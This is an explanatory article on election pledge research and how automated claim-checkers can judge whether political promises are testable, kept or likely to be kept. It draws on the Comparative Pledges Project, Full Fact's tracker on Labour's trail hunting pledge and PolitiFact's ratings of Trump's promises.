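# Election pledge fulfillment research and what automated claim-checkers can say about political promises

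## What pledge research measures and what a claim-checker is asked

An election pledge is a statement that commits a party to one specific action or outcome, clearly enough that people can later check whether it happened. Most pledges appear in a party's program (called a manifesto in Britain and a platform in the United States), which sets out before an election what the party would do in office. Political scientists have been collecting pledges from programs since the 1960s and counting how many were fulfilled. Voters and journalists can now put similar questions to a claim-checker, an AI system that assesses political statements, such as a fact-checker's tool or a general chatbot.

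Researchers count fulfilled pledges because of an old account of what elections are for. Parties say what they will do, voters choose between the offers, and the winner claims a mandate to carry out its program. At the next election, voters judge the government on what it delivered. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2003) called this promissory representation. Voters do seem to judge governments this way. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, Thomson and Schneider (2026) report that governing parties (parties that held executive office after the election in which they made their pledges) tend to lose more votes when they keep a smaller share of their pledges. In a survey experiment in the United States, they described politicians who had kept or broken a clear promise. Respondents punished the promise-breaker even when the description explained the international constraints that had made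 the promise hard to keep.

The French theorist Bernard Manin argued in 1997 that voters know, or ought to know, that candidates may not honor their commitments. Parties also have reasons to make pledges they do not expect to keep. An ambitious pledge can please a faction inside the party or serve as an opening bid in coalition talks. Republican platforms in the United States regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, though the party had no realistic prospect of winning the majorities in Congress needed to pass it. A program does not necessarily predict what a party will do, so how much weight voters should give it depends on how often parties keep their pledges.

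### From Pomper to the Comparative Pledges Project

Gerald Pomper published one of the earliest pledge counts in 1968, using American party platforms, and extended it with Susan Lederman in 1980. Others applied the method abroad. Colin Rallings studied Britain and Canada, Terry Royed compared Britain under Thatcher with the United States under Reagan, and Robert Thomson worked on the Netherlands and Ireland. These scholars did not all define a pledge the same way, so the percentages from their studies were not safely comparable.

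The Comparative Pledges Project, a loose network of researchers, set out to fix this. Eleven of them pooled their data in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017). They recoded older material to a common definition and added thousands of new pledges, for a total of 18,743 from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. The book that followed, *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson, 2019), also covers 12 countries: the United States, Canada, Bulgaria and nine in Western Europe. These are the countries the researchers happened to specialize in, not a random sample of democracies, and the Dutch and Spanish data cover only social and economic policy.

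Pledge researchers read a party's program and list its pledges. After the term of office, they check legislation, ministerial decrees, budget figures and other records, and rate each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled. A separate line of research measures whether parties that talk a lot about a theme, such as health, go on to spend more on it. A party could increase health spending and still break every specific promise it had made about hospitals.

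The lists of pledges suggest that parties make checkable promises about important matters. Under Reagan, the Republicans at least partly fulfilled pledges to cut certain taxes and tighten eligibility for food stamps, but did not deliver the youth minimum wage they had promised. The British Conservatives promised to sell off public housing and privatize state companies, and did both.

A subtler limitation is that this research counts a pledge as fulfilled if the pledged thing happened, whether or not the party caused it. Thomson and colleagues found that 45 percent of opposition parties' pledges in Germany were at least partly fulfilled, although those parties held no executive office. Sometimes a governing party had made a similar pledge, and sometimes any government would have enacted the policy.

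### What the public believes

The main finding is that governing parties at least partly fulfill a majority of their pledges, about 59 percent across the twelve countries. Most people would not expect this. Thomson and colleagues note that in 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey from the 2000s, more people disagreed than agreed that elected MPs "try to keep the promises" of their campaigns. In Britain in 2006, 23 percent agreed and 44 percent disagreed, with most of the rest in between, according to ARK's *Role of Government IV, ISSP, Britain, 2006*. Both shares were higher in Ireland, where 32 percent agreed and 51 percent disagreed, according to ARK's *ISSP Ireland*.

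The survey and the pledge counts conflict less than they first seem to, because the survey question is about whether individual politicians *try* to keep their promises, while the researchers count what happened to the pledges of whole parties. Someone can think that MPs are insincere and also that most of a manifesto becomes law. The counts are harder to reconcile with a more recent finding, reported in *Government Tracker FAQs* by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, that in 2024, 75 percent of Britons thought elected parties break most or all of their promises. That belief is about results, and it is wrong for the governments the researchers studied, at least if a half-kept promise counts as partly kept. Many voters may count such a promise as broken, and they may also remember one famous betrayal better than many routine successes. Whatever the explanation, a claim-checker that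 starts from popular opinion will underestimate how often parties keep their promises.

### A promise to ban trail hunting

Labour's 2024 manifesto includes the pledge "We will ban trail hunting" (p. 59). Labour won that year's election and governs alone with a majority.

The Hunting Act 2004 had already banned hunting foxes and other wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales, with some exceptions. In trail hunting, the hounds follow a scent that someone has laid beforehand, usually by dragging a cloth soaked in fox urine or another animal scent. Sometimes they pick up the scent of a live animal instead, then chase and kill it. Animal rights campaigners call the practice a smokescreen for illegal hunting. The Countryside Alliance, a rural lobby group, defends it as a social tradition that harms no live animals, and says hundreds of prosecutions a year suggest that the existing law works.

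Progress has been slow. The government first said it would consult the public in 2025, and the consultation opened on 26 March 2026. Two months later Full Fact's *Is the government on track with plans to ban trail hunting?* (2026) rated the pledge "in progress" and noted that ministers had not yet introduced a bill. The consultation closed in June with 184,000 responses. In September the government postponed its summary of the responses until later in the year, according to its consultation page, *Proposals to prohibit trail hunting in England and Wales* (2026). Analysis was continuing in mid-October, according to ShootingUK's *Corvid trap review to report by April 2027* (2026). In the meantime Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

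### Four questions about one promise

Someone who asks a claim-checker about this pledge may want to know whether it is a testable promise, whether the party has kept it, whether the party could keep it, or whether the party will keep it. People often switch between these questions in a single conversation without noticing, but the evidence that settles one may be nearly useless for another.

Whether a promise is testable depends on its wording and on what a reasonable voter would have taken the words to mean. Events after the election cannot make a vague promise testable. This problem is common. Full Fact's staff went through the Labour manifesto line by line and found nearly 300 pledges that looked measurable, but of the first 43 commitments on their list, 12 proved difficult or impossible to rate, according to *Our new Government Tracker is live*. One was a promise to train thousands more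 family doctors, which the manifesto worded unclearly and the government did not explain further. The pledge to ban trail hunting is easier to check because a ban either becomes law or does not, although the manifesto neither defined trail hunting nor gave a deadline.

To find out whether a party has kept a pledge, a checker needs records such as an act of parliament, a budget line or an official statistic. The search can be laborious, but it concerns the past, and two careful people with the same documents should usually agree. The question is also narrow. Labour promised an extra two million health service appointments a year in England and delivered more than that, so Full Fact rated the pledge as achieved. Full Fact's *Broken promises?* also questions whether the promise meant much, because the rise was smaller than in the previous year, under the Conservatives. That comparison doesn't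 affect whether Labour kept its pledge, so it shouldn't change a claim-checker's verdict.

Whether a party *could* keep a pledge calls for a feasibility judgment about the legal powers, votes, money and time it would require. For a trail hunting ban, much of the evidence is in the *Consultation on Proposals to Prohibit Trail Hunting in England and Wales* (2026) from Defra, the environment department. Defra considers that an effective ban needs primary legislation, meaning a new act of parliament, and that hunting with dogs in Wales is a matter for Westminster, so the UK government can legislate for both countries. It has also drafted a definition, based on directing a dog to follow a laid scent that comes from a wild mammal or imitates one. A government with a parliamentary majority can ban trail hunting if it chooses to, but it could not simply choose to meet the Conservative promise to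 cut net migration to the "tens of thousands". As Thomson and Schneider describe, the government of the time faced European free-movement rules it could not change alone, employers who relied on migrant labor and an unsettled economy.

Whether the party *will* keep the pledge is a forecast, and no document can settle it. The checker has to combine the record of similar pledges with what is known about this one and give a probability. Human fact-checkers are wary of forecasting. Full Fact rates a pledge "appears on track" when it looks likely to succeed and "appears off track" when it looks unlikely to. It uses "in progress", its rating for the trail hunting pledge, when work has begun but its staff cannot confidently place the pledge in either group, so a claim-checker should not read that rating as a mild yes.

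### Base rate, reference class, calibration

Forecasting a pledge takes three ideas from statistics.

A base rate is the share of pledges in a defined group that the parties fulfilled. Thomson and colleagues studied 575 pledges by governing parties in the United Kingdom and found that the parties at least partly fulfilled 494 of them, a base rate of 86 percent. Someone who knew only that a British governing party had made a pledge could reasonably start from that figure.

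The group of pledges used to calculate a base rate is its reference class, and the choice of group can change the rate considerably. In the same data, Swedish parties that governed alone without a parliamentary majority at least partly fulfilled 112 of 129 pledges (87 percent), while parties in a majority coalition at least partly fulfilled 92 of 135 (68 percent). The combined Swedish base rate is 77 percent, which describes neither kind of government well. For the trail hunting pledge, possible reference classes include all pledges by British governing parties, pledges to ban something, and pledges that still lacked a bill nearly two years after the election. Their base rates may differ, and researchers have published figures for only some of them.

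Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a claim-checker gives each of twenty pledges a 70 percent chance of being kept, it is well calibrated at that level if the parties keep fourteen and overconfident if they keep nine. A single pledge is very little evidence of calibration. If the ban on trail hunting becomes law, a checker that gave it 70 percent and one that gave it 95 percent will both look right, and we would need many other forecasts from each to know which to trust.

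### Two answers to "will they do it?"

A careless answer relies on one fact. It might be "no", because politicians break their promises and two years have passed without a ban, or "yes", because the ban is in the manifesto and Labour has the votes. The pledge counts contradict the popular belief that politicians break their promises, and the two years without a ban show only that Labour has not kept the pledge *so far*. The reasons for "yes" show only that Labour could keep it. Neither answer gives a date by which the ban should exist, so neither could turn out wrong.

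A longer, more careful answer might say that Labour promised to ban trail hunting in England and Wales but set no deadline, so it is sensible to assume, as Full Fact does, that the deadline is the end of this parliament, in 2029 at the latest. As of mid-October 2026, officials were still analyzing the consultation, and the government had committed only to introducing a bill "when parliamentary time allows". It has the power to pass one. British governing parties have at least partly fulfilled most of their pledges, which is encouraging, but that record is measured from election day, and more than two of this pledge's five years have already passed. Full Fact's *Government Tracker* reports that Burnham has said he is "going to work to the 2024 manifesto". The Countryside Alliance, which says that more than 91,000 people answered the consultation through its joint campaign alone, is lobbying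 him to reconsider. On this evidence, a ban by 2029 looks more likely than not. That estimate would rise if the government published a bill and fall if it missed another date.

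## Deciding whether a statement is a testable pledge

Before a claim-checker looks for evidence about "We will ban trail hunting", it has to determine whether the sentence is a pledge. The Comparative Pledges Project defines a pledge narrowly, as one specific and checkable action or outcome. In practice, a sentence is a pledge only if the party's own words, rather than the checker, supply the criterion for success.

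Thomson and colleagues count statements with "we support" or "we favor" as pledges, as well as those with "we will", as long as the party backs the action unequivocally. They reject "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families", despite its firm wording, because no evidence could settle whether a government had done so.

Many statements are harder to classify. "We will cut the basic rate of income tax from 20 percent to 15 percent by 2029" is clearly testable, and it would still be testable without the date, since the checker can use the end of the term as the deadline. Without the figures, "we will cut income tax" is less clearly testable. A tiny cut would satisfy the words, and the checker would have to decide how to judge a government that lowered one rate and raised another.

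"We will make housing more affordable" is not a testable pledge, because affordability could mean house prices relative to earnings, rents, or monthly mortgage payments, and these can move in opposite directions. When interest rates fall, mortgage payments may drop while prices rise faster than wages, so the verdict would depend on which measure the checker picked. A promise to bring the average house price below seven times average earnings would be testable because it specifies the measure.

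### The case for a broader definition

Some scholars prefer a broader definition that also includes generic commitments, like the one about housing, and leaves the researcher to work out what would count as success. Counting these broad pledges adds more than a third to the total in the Swedish manifestos analyzed in *“We will Reduce Taxes” Identifying Election Pledges with Language Models* (Fornaciari, Runeson and colleagues, 2021), where 23 percent of sentences contained a narrow pledge and another 9 percent a broad one.

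The broad definition captures more of what a party offered and keeps the party from escaping scrutiny by writing vaguely. But it also lets two checkers with different politics judge the same promise by different standards while both remain faithful to the text. A claim-checker has a particular reason to prefer the narrow definition, because its users may mistake a standard it made up for the party's own. Another reason is that the 86 percent figure for British governing parties counts only narrow pledges, so it is not a base rate for vague promises.

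Even the narrow definition leaves room for judgment. *Narrow but underdetermined*, an article on the problems of coding real programs, notes that coders may give different weight to different parts of a statement, and that some words mean different things to different audiences. Suppose a party promises to cut employers' taxes so that firms can create 2,000 jobs. One coder might treat the tax cut as the pledge and the jobs as the reason for it, while another might treat the jobs as the pledge.

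"We will ban trail hunting" has a milder form of the same problem. Campaigners who regard trail hunting as a cover for fox hunting may have heard a promise that hounds would stop killing foxes, but the pledge is only to ban trail hunting. A checker should therefore test whether a law prohibits trail hunting, and treat whether hounds still kill foxes as a separate question about how well the law works.

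### How often experts agree

Nine of the Project's researchers, working from the same definition, independently marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 program. Together they marked 99 different statements. Thomson and colleagues compared every pair of researchers and found that, on average, both had marked 74 percent of the 99 statements, or about 73.

This formula is strict. If two researchers both passed over a statement that a third had marked, it counted against them even though they agreed with each other. The formula also leaves out every sentence that nobody marked, and these usually make up most of a manifesto and are the easiest to agree on. The 74 percent therefore can't be compared with a model's accuracy over a whole manifesto, which includes those easy sentences.

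Agreement was higher in studies of single countries: 80 percent in Ireland, 87 in Spain, 88 in the Netherlands and 94 in Sweden. It was 84 percent for the United States and Britain together, where the researchers used a broader definition. Coders who specialize in one country know what its politicians mean by a phrase. They may also have picked up each other's habits, which would raise agreement without making the labels more correct.

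Fornaciari and colleagues found lower agreement in Sweden. Two trained annotators labeled the same 100 sentences and reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator marked about 32 sentences as pledges, the average for the Swedish data, they disagreed on about 17. About 24 sentences would have been marked by both annotators and about 41 by at least one, which is an overlap of roughly 58 percent on the Project's formula.

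A machine trained on such labels learns the annotators' habits along with the definition. In this example, a model that copied one annotator perfectly would still disagree with the other on 17 of every 100 sentences. Past a certain point, a higher score may only mean better imitation of whoever wrote the labels, and more training data from the same annotators would not fix this. Stefan Mueller, in a doctoral thesis on election promises, advises researchers to collect several codings of each sentence and report the uncertainty. A claim-checker could use such codings to estimate what share of experts would call a sentence a pledge. If that share is near half, it should label the classification as disputed. The effort is worthwhile because experts agree much more readily on whether a party kept a pledge than on whether a statement was a pledge.

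### What voters count as a promise

Mueller also gave the statements from the nine-researcher test to 90 online workers, with detailed instructions, and collected 3,660 codings. The workers disagreed among themselves, as the experts had, but they also had a much broader idea of what a promise is. Mueller suggests this broader idea may help explain why the public thinks parties keep fewer promises than researchers find. That would follow if voters tend to count vague promises as broken, which the exercise did not test.

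The narrow definition does not require a promise to be sincere or realistic, and a claim-checker should not add those requirements, even though some voters may also hesitate to call something a promise if it sounds insincere or unrealistic. Feasibility should be judged separately. A checker that dropped unrealistic pledges at this stage would drop the ones most likely to fail, which would make parties look more reliable than they are. The Republican promise of a constitutional amendment banning abortion was a testable pledge, even though it had little chance of being fulfilled.

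Mueller's result is more useful for understanding the user. Someone who asks whether a party "broke its promise on housing" probably means something broader than a sentence that nine political scientists would mark as a pledge. If the checker replies only that there was no pledge, the user may reasonably feel it is defending the party on a technicality. The checker should also say that the party did raise the expectation, but in words too vague to test.

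### Detecting pledges automatically

Fornaciari and colleagues report that an annotator needs several days of training to find pledges by hand, and then six to eight hours for each manifesto. They used almost 13,000 labeled sentences from Swedish and Indian manifestos to train versions of BERT, an early language model, to distinguish pledges from other sentences.

Each model's score is its F1 averaged over the pledge and non-pledge classes, with 100 being perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are pledges) and recall (the share of pledges that the model flags). The best models scored 85 on Swedish manifestos and 77 on Indian ones, while a much simpler method based on counting words and short phrases scored 74 and 73, respectively. When a model trained on one country's manifestos was tested on the other's, scores fell to about 70 for India and 60 for Sweden.

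Much of what the models learned was probably stock wording and formatting. Phrases such as "will be set up" and "over the next" were typical of Indian pledges, and in the Swedish texts a bullet point was a strong sign of a pledge. A model that relies on such cues could easily accept "we promise safety to all children", which Fornaciari and colleagues give as an example of strong language with nothing to test. Including the preceding sentence lowered the models' scores by up to ten points. The researchers conclude that pledges are mostly self-contained, but this result applies only to the models they tested. A claim-checker should still read the whole passage, because the next line may well contain a target or a date.

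Fornaciari and colleagues recommend favoring precision, so that researchers start from a smaller set of likely pledges. For a claim-checker, missing a real pledge is usually the worse error, because the user has already chosen the sentence and the checker will wrongly report that the party cannot be held to it.

Other researchers have tried to score how specific a promise is. In *Deep Ordinal Regression for Pledge Specificity Prediction*, Subramanian, Cohn and Baldwin (2019) labeled over 12,000 sentences from Australian manifestos on a seven-level scale that Pomper and Lederman devised in 1980. The last column of the table below applies the narrow test to an example from each level.

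| Level | Example | Share of sentences | Testable on the party's own words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not a pledge | "We have modernised Australia's industrial relations system" | 67.0% | No |
| 2. Rhetorical | "We will put our country first" | 3.5% | No |
| 3. General | "Labor will build a stronger and more productive economy" | 7.8% | No |
| 4. Continuity | Retain the voluntary health insurance system | 2.5% | Yes |
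| 5. Goal | Create 2,000 jobs in Adelaide | 3.9% | Yes |
| 6. Action | "support effective voluntary family planning" | 7.4% | Doubtful |
| 7. Detailed | Invest $1 million in the Exeter Community Precinct | 8.0% | Yes |

About a third of the sentences that contained any sort of promise were only rhetorical or general. A higher rank on the scale does not always mean that a promise is easier to test. The promise of 2,000 jobs ranks below the promise to support family planning because it doesn't say how it would be achieved, yet it is much easier to check. A claim-checker that accepted every promise above a certain level would therefore make mistakes whatever level it used.

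Even the best model's predictions were weak. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the human labels, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Sentence length alone had a correlation of 0.21.

Later work achieved better scores on a somewhat different task. Vestergaard (*Why all these promises?*, 2025) had eight people code 65,630 short manifesto statements and used a large part of them to train ELECTRA, another small language model. The model then coded 330,850 statements from 11 countries. F1 was at least 0.88 (88 on the scale above), and kappa agreement was at least 0.81 for both the human coders and the model.

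Vestergaard looked for commitments, meaning statements in which a party takes high responsibility for a future policy. A coder can judge that largely from the wording, which may be why agreement was so good. But "we will increase" can express high responsibility even if nobody could measure the increase, and "we favor", which the Project accepts, sounds like a much weaker commitment. A claim-checker could use such a model to find candidate pledges and would then have to test each one for a criterion.

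Today's general-purpose language models are far more capable than BERT or ELECTRA, so the older scores do not show what the newer models can do. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) reports that they can locate parties' policy positions from manifestos better than experts can. This suggests good reading comprehension, but placing a party on an issue does not require deciding whether a sentence is testable. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) comes closer to that task, since it prompts a language model to extract "exactly the 3 most specific, verifiable promises" from a Greek minister's speech.

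Requiring a fixed number of three pledges is a mistake for a claim-checker. A speech with no verifiable promise would still yield three, and a speech with ten would lose seven. It would be better to let the model return an empty list and to make it quote the words that supply the criterion for each pledge. Neither study's results measure pledge detection under the narrow definition, so a developer would have to test that separately, on sentences that several experts have coded. The test should include many firm sentences with no criterion and soft ones with a clear criterion, because a model that relies on tone will misclassify them.

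### Vague, compound and conditional statements

A claim-checker should always classify the party's sentence, not the user's paraphrase, because small differences can change the verdict. If one party promises to cut a tax rate from 20 percent to 15 and another promises to cut it to 17.5, the Project treats the pledges as similar but distinct. A government that cuts the rate to 17.5 percent has kept the second promise fully and the first only partly.

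For a vague statement, the checker should first search the rest of the program for a measure, an amount or a date. If it finds none, it should report that the statement is not testable as worded and name what is missing. It should not give a verdict of kept or broken, or a probability. For the housing promise, it could still report what has happened to prices, rents and mortgage payments since the election, and make clear that it chose these measures itself.

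A **compound** statement needs to be split into separate pledges. Suppose Labour had written "We will ban trail hunting and hire 100 wildlife officers by 2027". If the government passed the ban but hired nobody, it would have kept one of two pledges. A checker that left the sentence whole would probably call it partly fulfilled. The usual statistic counts pledges that were at least partly fulfilled, so the party would score one out of one instead of one out of two.

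Earlier models that labeled manifesto statements needed someone to mark the boundaries first. *Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025) tests models that split and label raw political text together, with competitive accuracy. After the text is split, the checker must still determine whether "by 2027" applies to the ban as well as the hiring, and flag the ambiguity if the grammar allows both readings. It must do this before passing each piece to a retrieval system such as *PledgeTracker* (2025), which looks for evidence of progress.

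For a **conditional** statement, the checker should record the condition and the action separately. "We will cut the basic rate to 15 percent once the budget is in surplus" is testable because official figures show whether there is a surplus. If there never is one, the party has neither kept nor broken its pledge, and the checker should report that the condition was not met. "We will cut the basic rate when circumstances allow" hardly expresses unequivocal support for a cut, because the party can always claim that circumstances did not allow it. The checker should treat it as vague.

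A condition counts only if it was in the original promise. Ministers now say they will introduce a bill on trail hunting "when parliamentary time allows", but Labour's manifesto said "We will ban trail hunting", so the checker should judge the party by the manifesto's wording.

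## Judging whether a pledge was kept

"We will ban trail hunting" is a testable pledge, so a claim-checker can assess whether it was kept. The checker should set the criterion and the deadline before gathering the relevant laws, budgets and statistics, and then assign a verdict. If it reads the evidence first, it can easily choose a criterion that the evidence happens to meet.

The criterion and any deadline come from the party's own words. Here the criterion is a law that prohibits trail hunting. In the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump promised dozens of times to stop the war between Russia and Ukraine in 24 hours. Sherman and Jacobson, in *Trump said he kept all of his promises. Our MAGA-Meter disagrees* (2026), count that promise as broken, and a later peace deal would not change that rating.

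Most pledges have no date, so the deadline is normally the end of the government's term, which for Labour means 2029 at the latest. A government can shorten its term by calling an early election, as Justin Trudeau did in Canada in 2021, less than two years into his second term. The Polimeter, a promise tracker run by Canadian political scientists, counted 165 of that government's 343 promises as broken. Its team blames the early election more than the pandemic, according to Policy Options (2025). Trudeau might have kept many of those promises with two more years, but he chose the election date, so it is fair to judge him on what he had done by then.

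The kind of pledge determines which verdict is possible before a government's term ends. A promise to ban something can be kept at any point in the term, but it cannot be judged broken until the term is over. A status quo pledge, a promise to keep something as it is, can be broken early but not judged kept early. For example, a promise not to raise income tax is broken on the day the tax goes up, and is kept only if the term ends without an increase.

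Evidence can also go out of date. For example, courts have blocked some of Trump's executive orders on diversity programs, and a checker that considered only the signing would miss this. A checker should look for repeals, rulings and expiry dates as well as the original decision, and date its verdict.

### What "partly fulfilled" covers

Suppose a party promises to cut a tax from 25 percent to 20 percent but cuts it only to 23 percent. The pledge is partly fulfilled, because the rate fell by two of the five promised points. It would have been fully fulfilled if the rate had fallen to 20 percent, and not fulfilled if the rate had stayed at 25 percent or risen.

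This category is wide enough to include both a cut to 24.5 percent and a cut to 20.5 percent, though most taxpayers would see the first as a token gesture and the second as nearly what the party had promised. Researchers who compare thousands of pledges need a small number of categories, but a claim-checker checking a single pledge can report that the government delivered two of the five points, which tells the user more and is much harder to dispute.

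Promises with many parts also tend to be rated partly fulfilled. Trudeau's government promised to carry out the 48 recommendations that Louise Arbour, a former judge, made on the toxic culture in Canada's armed forces, and it fully implemented 17 of them. A checker would normally split a compound statement into separate pledges, but counting this promise as 48 pledges would give it too much weight relative to the rest of the platform. It seems better to keep it whole, call it partly fulfilled and give the count.

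A government's score can depend on how partly kept promises are counted. Policy Options reports that Trudeau's last government fully kept 44 percent of its promises and partly kept another 32 percent. Its score is therefore 44 percent if only fully kept promises count, or 76 percent if partly kept ones count too, and a checker that quotes either number has to specify which definition it uses.

### How often researchers agree on the verdict

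Thomson and colleagues tested how consistently researchers judge whether a pledge was kept, separately from how consistently they identify pledges. Seven researchers independently judged the same 40 pledges. On average, two of them gave the same verdict on 93 percent, or about 37 pledges. Agreement on which statements were pledges was much lower, at 74 percent, but that figure comes from a strict formula that exaggerates the gap.

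However, the organizers gave the seven researchers the evidence on each pledge, so the test covers only the step from evidence to verdict. In ordinary use, one checker may find an act of parliament while another finds the act and a court ruling that suspended it. Suppose two checkers find equivalent evidence for 80 percent of pledges and agree on 93 percent of those, but agree on only half of the rest. Their overall agreement would drop to about 84 percent. The 93 percent therefore doesn't measure the reliability of a claim-checker that does its own searching, perhaps with a retrieval system such as PledgeTracker.

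Researchers can also agree on a wrong verdict. If the file on a pledge had left out a later repeal, all seven researchers could have made the same mistake. Some agreement also comes from chance. Two people who assigned verdicts at random, each calling 70 percent of pledges "at least partly fulfilled" and the rest "not fulfilled", would still agree 58 percent of the time. And because all seven were pledge researchers, the test doesn't show whether a government's press office, or its opponents, would judge the pledges the same way.

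### Four trackers compared

Published trackers differ in which promises they include and when they judge them, as well as in the names of their verdicts.

| Tracker | Which promises | Verdicts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative Pledges Project | All pledges in party programs that meet its narrow definition (only social and economic policy in some countries) | Fully, partly or not fulfilled | After the term |
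| Polimeter | Formal campaign commitments in platforms, press releases and documents sent to Canada's parliamentary budget officer | Fulfilled, partially fulfilled, broken | During and after the term |
| PolitiFact | A selection by its journalists: 75 promises for Trump's second term, 100 for Joe Biden | Kept, Compromise, Broken, Stalled, In the Works | During the term, with updates |
| Full Fact's Government Tracker | Commitments in Labour's 2024 manifesto that look measurable | Include achieved, appears on track, in progress, appears off track | During the term, with updates |

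The Project and the Polimeter try to count every pledge that qualifies, so a minor administrative change has the same weight as a reform of the health service. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, instead selects promises, such as Biden's "top 100" (Sherman 2021, *PolitiFact's Biden Promise Tracker*). Readers probably care more about such a list, but prominent promises may well be harder to keep than the average pledge. PolitiFact's percentages cover only the promises it chose, so a checker should not use them as a base rate for all of a president's promises.

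PolitiFact also accepts looser wording than the Project does. It defines a promise as a statement about a future action or outcome that people can verify, which is close to the Project's definition. Yet one of the headline promises in *MAGA-Meter*, its tracker for Trump's second term, is "We'll be looking very, very seriously at full pardons". The Project would probably not accept this as unequivocal support for pardons. The wording didn't affect the verdict, because Trump pardoned the January 6 defendants on his first day back in office. If he had seriously considered pardons but granted none, the promise would have been hard to rate.

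The most important distinction for a claim-checker is between final and interim verdicts. The MAGA-Meter's latest counts from before the November 2026 midterm elections were 15 promises kept, 3 compromises, 3 broken, 22 stalled and 32 in the works, so 54 of the 75 promises had no final verdict. Someone could use this scorecard to report that Trump had kept only 20 percent of his promises or, by leaving out the unfinished ones, that he had at least partly kept 86 percent (18 of 21).

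Neither figure is comparable with the Project's rates. The 20 percent treats every unfinished promise as a failure. The 86 percent covers only promises that PolitiFact could settle early, and these are likely to include many that a president can keep with a signature, while most failures become final only at the end of a term. (British governing parties also have a rate of 86 percent, but that is a coincidence.)

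### A law passed, a law in force, a result

An action pledge commits a party to do something, such as pass a law or sign an order, while an outcome pledge commits it to a result, such as lower prices. The same decision can completely fulfill an action pledge without bringing an outcome pledge any closer to being fulfilled.

PolitiFact's *Tracking politicians' promises* has examples of both. Trump said he would sign an executive order to bring back a planned park of statues, the National Garden of American Heroes. His signature would fulfill that part of the promise even if nobody built the park. He also said "We want all votes counted by election night", and an order cannot fulfill that unless officials finish counting in time. His promise of a missile defense shield falls between these. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion for it, which is progress, but funding alone does not fulfill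 the promise.

PolitiFact rates promises on verifiable outcomes, not intentions or effort. An outcome can be a completed action, so a pardon counts once the president has granted it. In the first week of Trump's second term, PolitiFact explained that most of his executive orders were not enough on their own to keep his promises. Some only told agencies to start work, and others were likely to face court challenges or needed the cooperation of Congress or foreign governments.

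For trail hunting, the distinction could matter in 2029. Acts of Parliament often take effect some time after they pass, and the Hunting Act 2004 came into force three months later. Suppose Parliament passes a ban just before the next election and the ban takes effect just after it. A checker that tests whether the law has passed would rate the pledge fully fulfilled. The pledge would fail a test of whether trail hunting is illegal on election day, and might for years fail a test of whether hounds have stopped killing foxes.

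"Ban" ordinarily means that people may no longer do the thing, so the checker should require the law to be in force. Under this test, a pledge is only partly fulfilled if the act has passed but not yet taken effect. Others might reasonably call it fully fulfilled, since the government has done everything that required a vote, so the checker should explain which test it used.

Parties sometimes choose an action pledge because they don't control the result. According to Policy Options, Canadian federal parties regularly promise to negotiate with the provinces or to invest a certain sum because Ottawa cannot force provincial governments to meet a target. If the federal government invests the money, it has kept its promise, even if hospital waiting times don't fall. A user who asks about waiting times should hear both that the government kept its promise and what happened to the waiting times.

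### The White House list and the MAGA-Meter

On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms, the White House published a list of 127 "Promises Made, Promises Kept" from Trump's second term. Its opening, reproduced in Semblen's *President Trump’s Second Term* (2026), includes the claim that Trump has "kept more promises than any modern President". The White House offered no comparable count for other presidents, as News Made Clear's *White House claims 127 Trump promises kept, but counts steps towards goals* (2026) points out, so a checker has nothing to compare the 127 with.

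The White House's 127 and PolitiFact's 15 come from promises selected in different ways, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the two disagree about 112 promises. PolitiFact had chosen its 75 promises by the start of the term, before anyone knew how they would turn out. The White House went through everything Trump had said and published only what it considered successes. Its list doesn't give the total number of promises he made, so it couldn't show what share he had kept even if every entry were correct.

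The two can be compared only promise by promise, and for some promises there is no real dispute. Trump promised to free the people imprisoned over the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and he did. PolitiFact rates his pardon promise as kept, and Thompson (2026) accepts that entry even in a scathing report on the list, *Desperate White House Drops Absurd Trump Boasts on Eve of Election*.

The White House marked other entries as kept when they were only partly fulfilled. Trump promised to end taxes on Social Security, the federal pension program. The White House lists this as kept and cites a new deduction for older people. PolitiFact rated it a compromise because, as Sherman and Jacobson explain, the 2025 tax law did not eliminate the tax, does not help every recipient, and provides the break only through 2028. A year earlier, the White House's *200 Days of Winning* (2025) likewise marked "No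 Tax on Tips, No Tax on Overtime" as kept because Trump had signed the tax law. Trump had promised to end "all taxes on overtime," but PolitiFact says the law gave overtime pay a tax break.

The White House also counted steps toward a goal as achieving it. Trump promised to close the Department of Education. As evidence that he kept this promise, the White House cites his instruction to facilitate the closure and the department's plan to leave its Washington headquarters. The department still exists, so the promise has not been fully kept, but one could argue for "partly fulfilled", especially as the Supreme Court has allowed mass layoffs there.

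At least one entry was never a pledge. Trump said that "the ownership and control of Greenland is an absolute necessity", which is an opinion about what the country needs. If the statement is read generously as a promise to acquire Greenland, it remains unfulfilled, because the island is still part of the Kingdom of Denmark.

The verdict on the promise to "get your gas prices down" depends on the date. In February 2026, Sherman and Jacobson listed gasoline among the things that had become cheaper since Trump took office. Prices then surged with the war in Iran, and Thompson reports that the average had reached $3.46 a gallon when the White House marked the promise as kept. He adds that the average for Trump's second term had passed the record set under Biden. That compares whole terms, but the promise was to bring prices down from where they were. A checker should therefore compare the price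 at the start of the term with the price at the end. Until the term ends, it should report the current difference without a final verdict.

The critics are not always right either. Trump promised that within 24 hours he would shut down CBP One, a government app that let asylum seekers book appointments at the border. He was attacking the bookings, so if they stopped within a day, he kept the promise as most of his listeners would have understood it, despite Thompson's objection that the administration "repurposed" the app for people who want to deport themselves.

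### A $5,000 promise whose condition failed

In early October 2026, Trump promised to pay every adult US citizen $5,000 from tariff revenue if Republicans won both chambers of Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Latest $5,000 Election Promise* (2026). Republicans lost both chambers in November.

As with the tax cut that depended on a budget surplus, Trump has neither kept nor broken this promise, because he committed to act only in a situation that did not arise. Almost every manifesto pledge has a similar condition, that the party wins the election, so nobody accuses a defeated party of breaking its promises when it fails to carry out its program.

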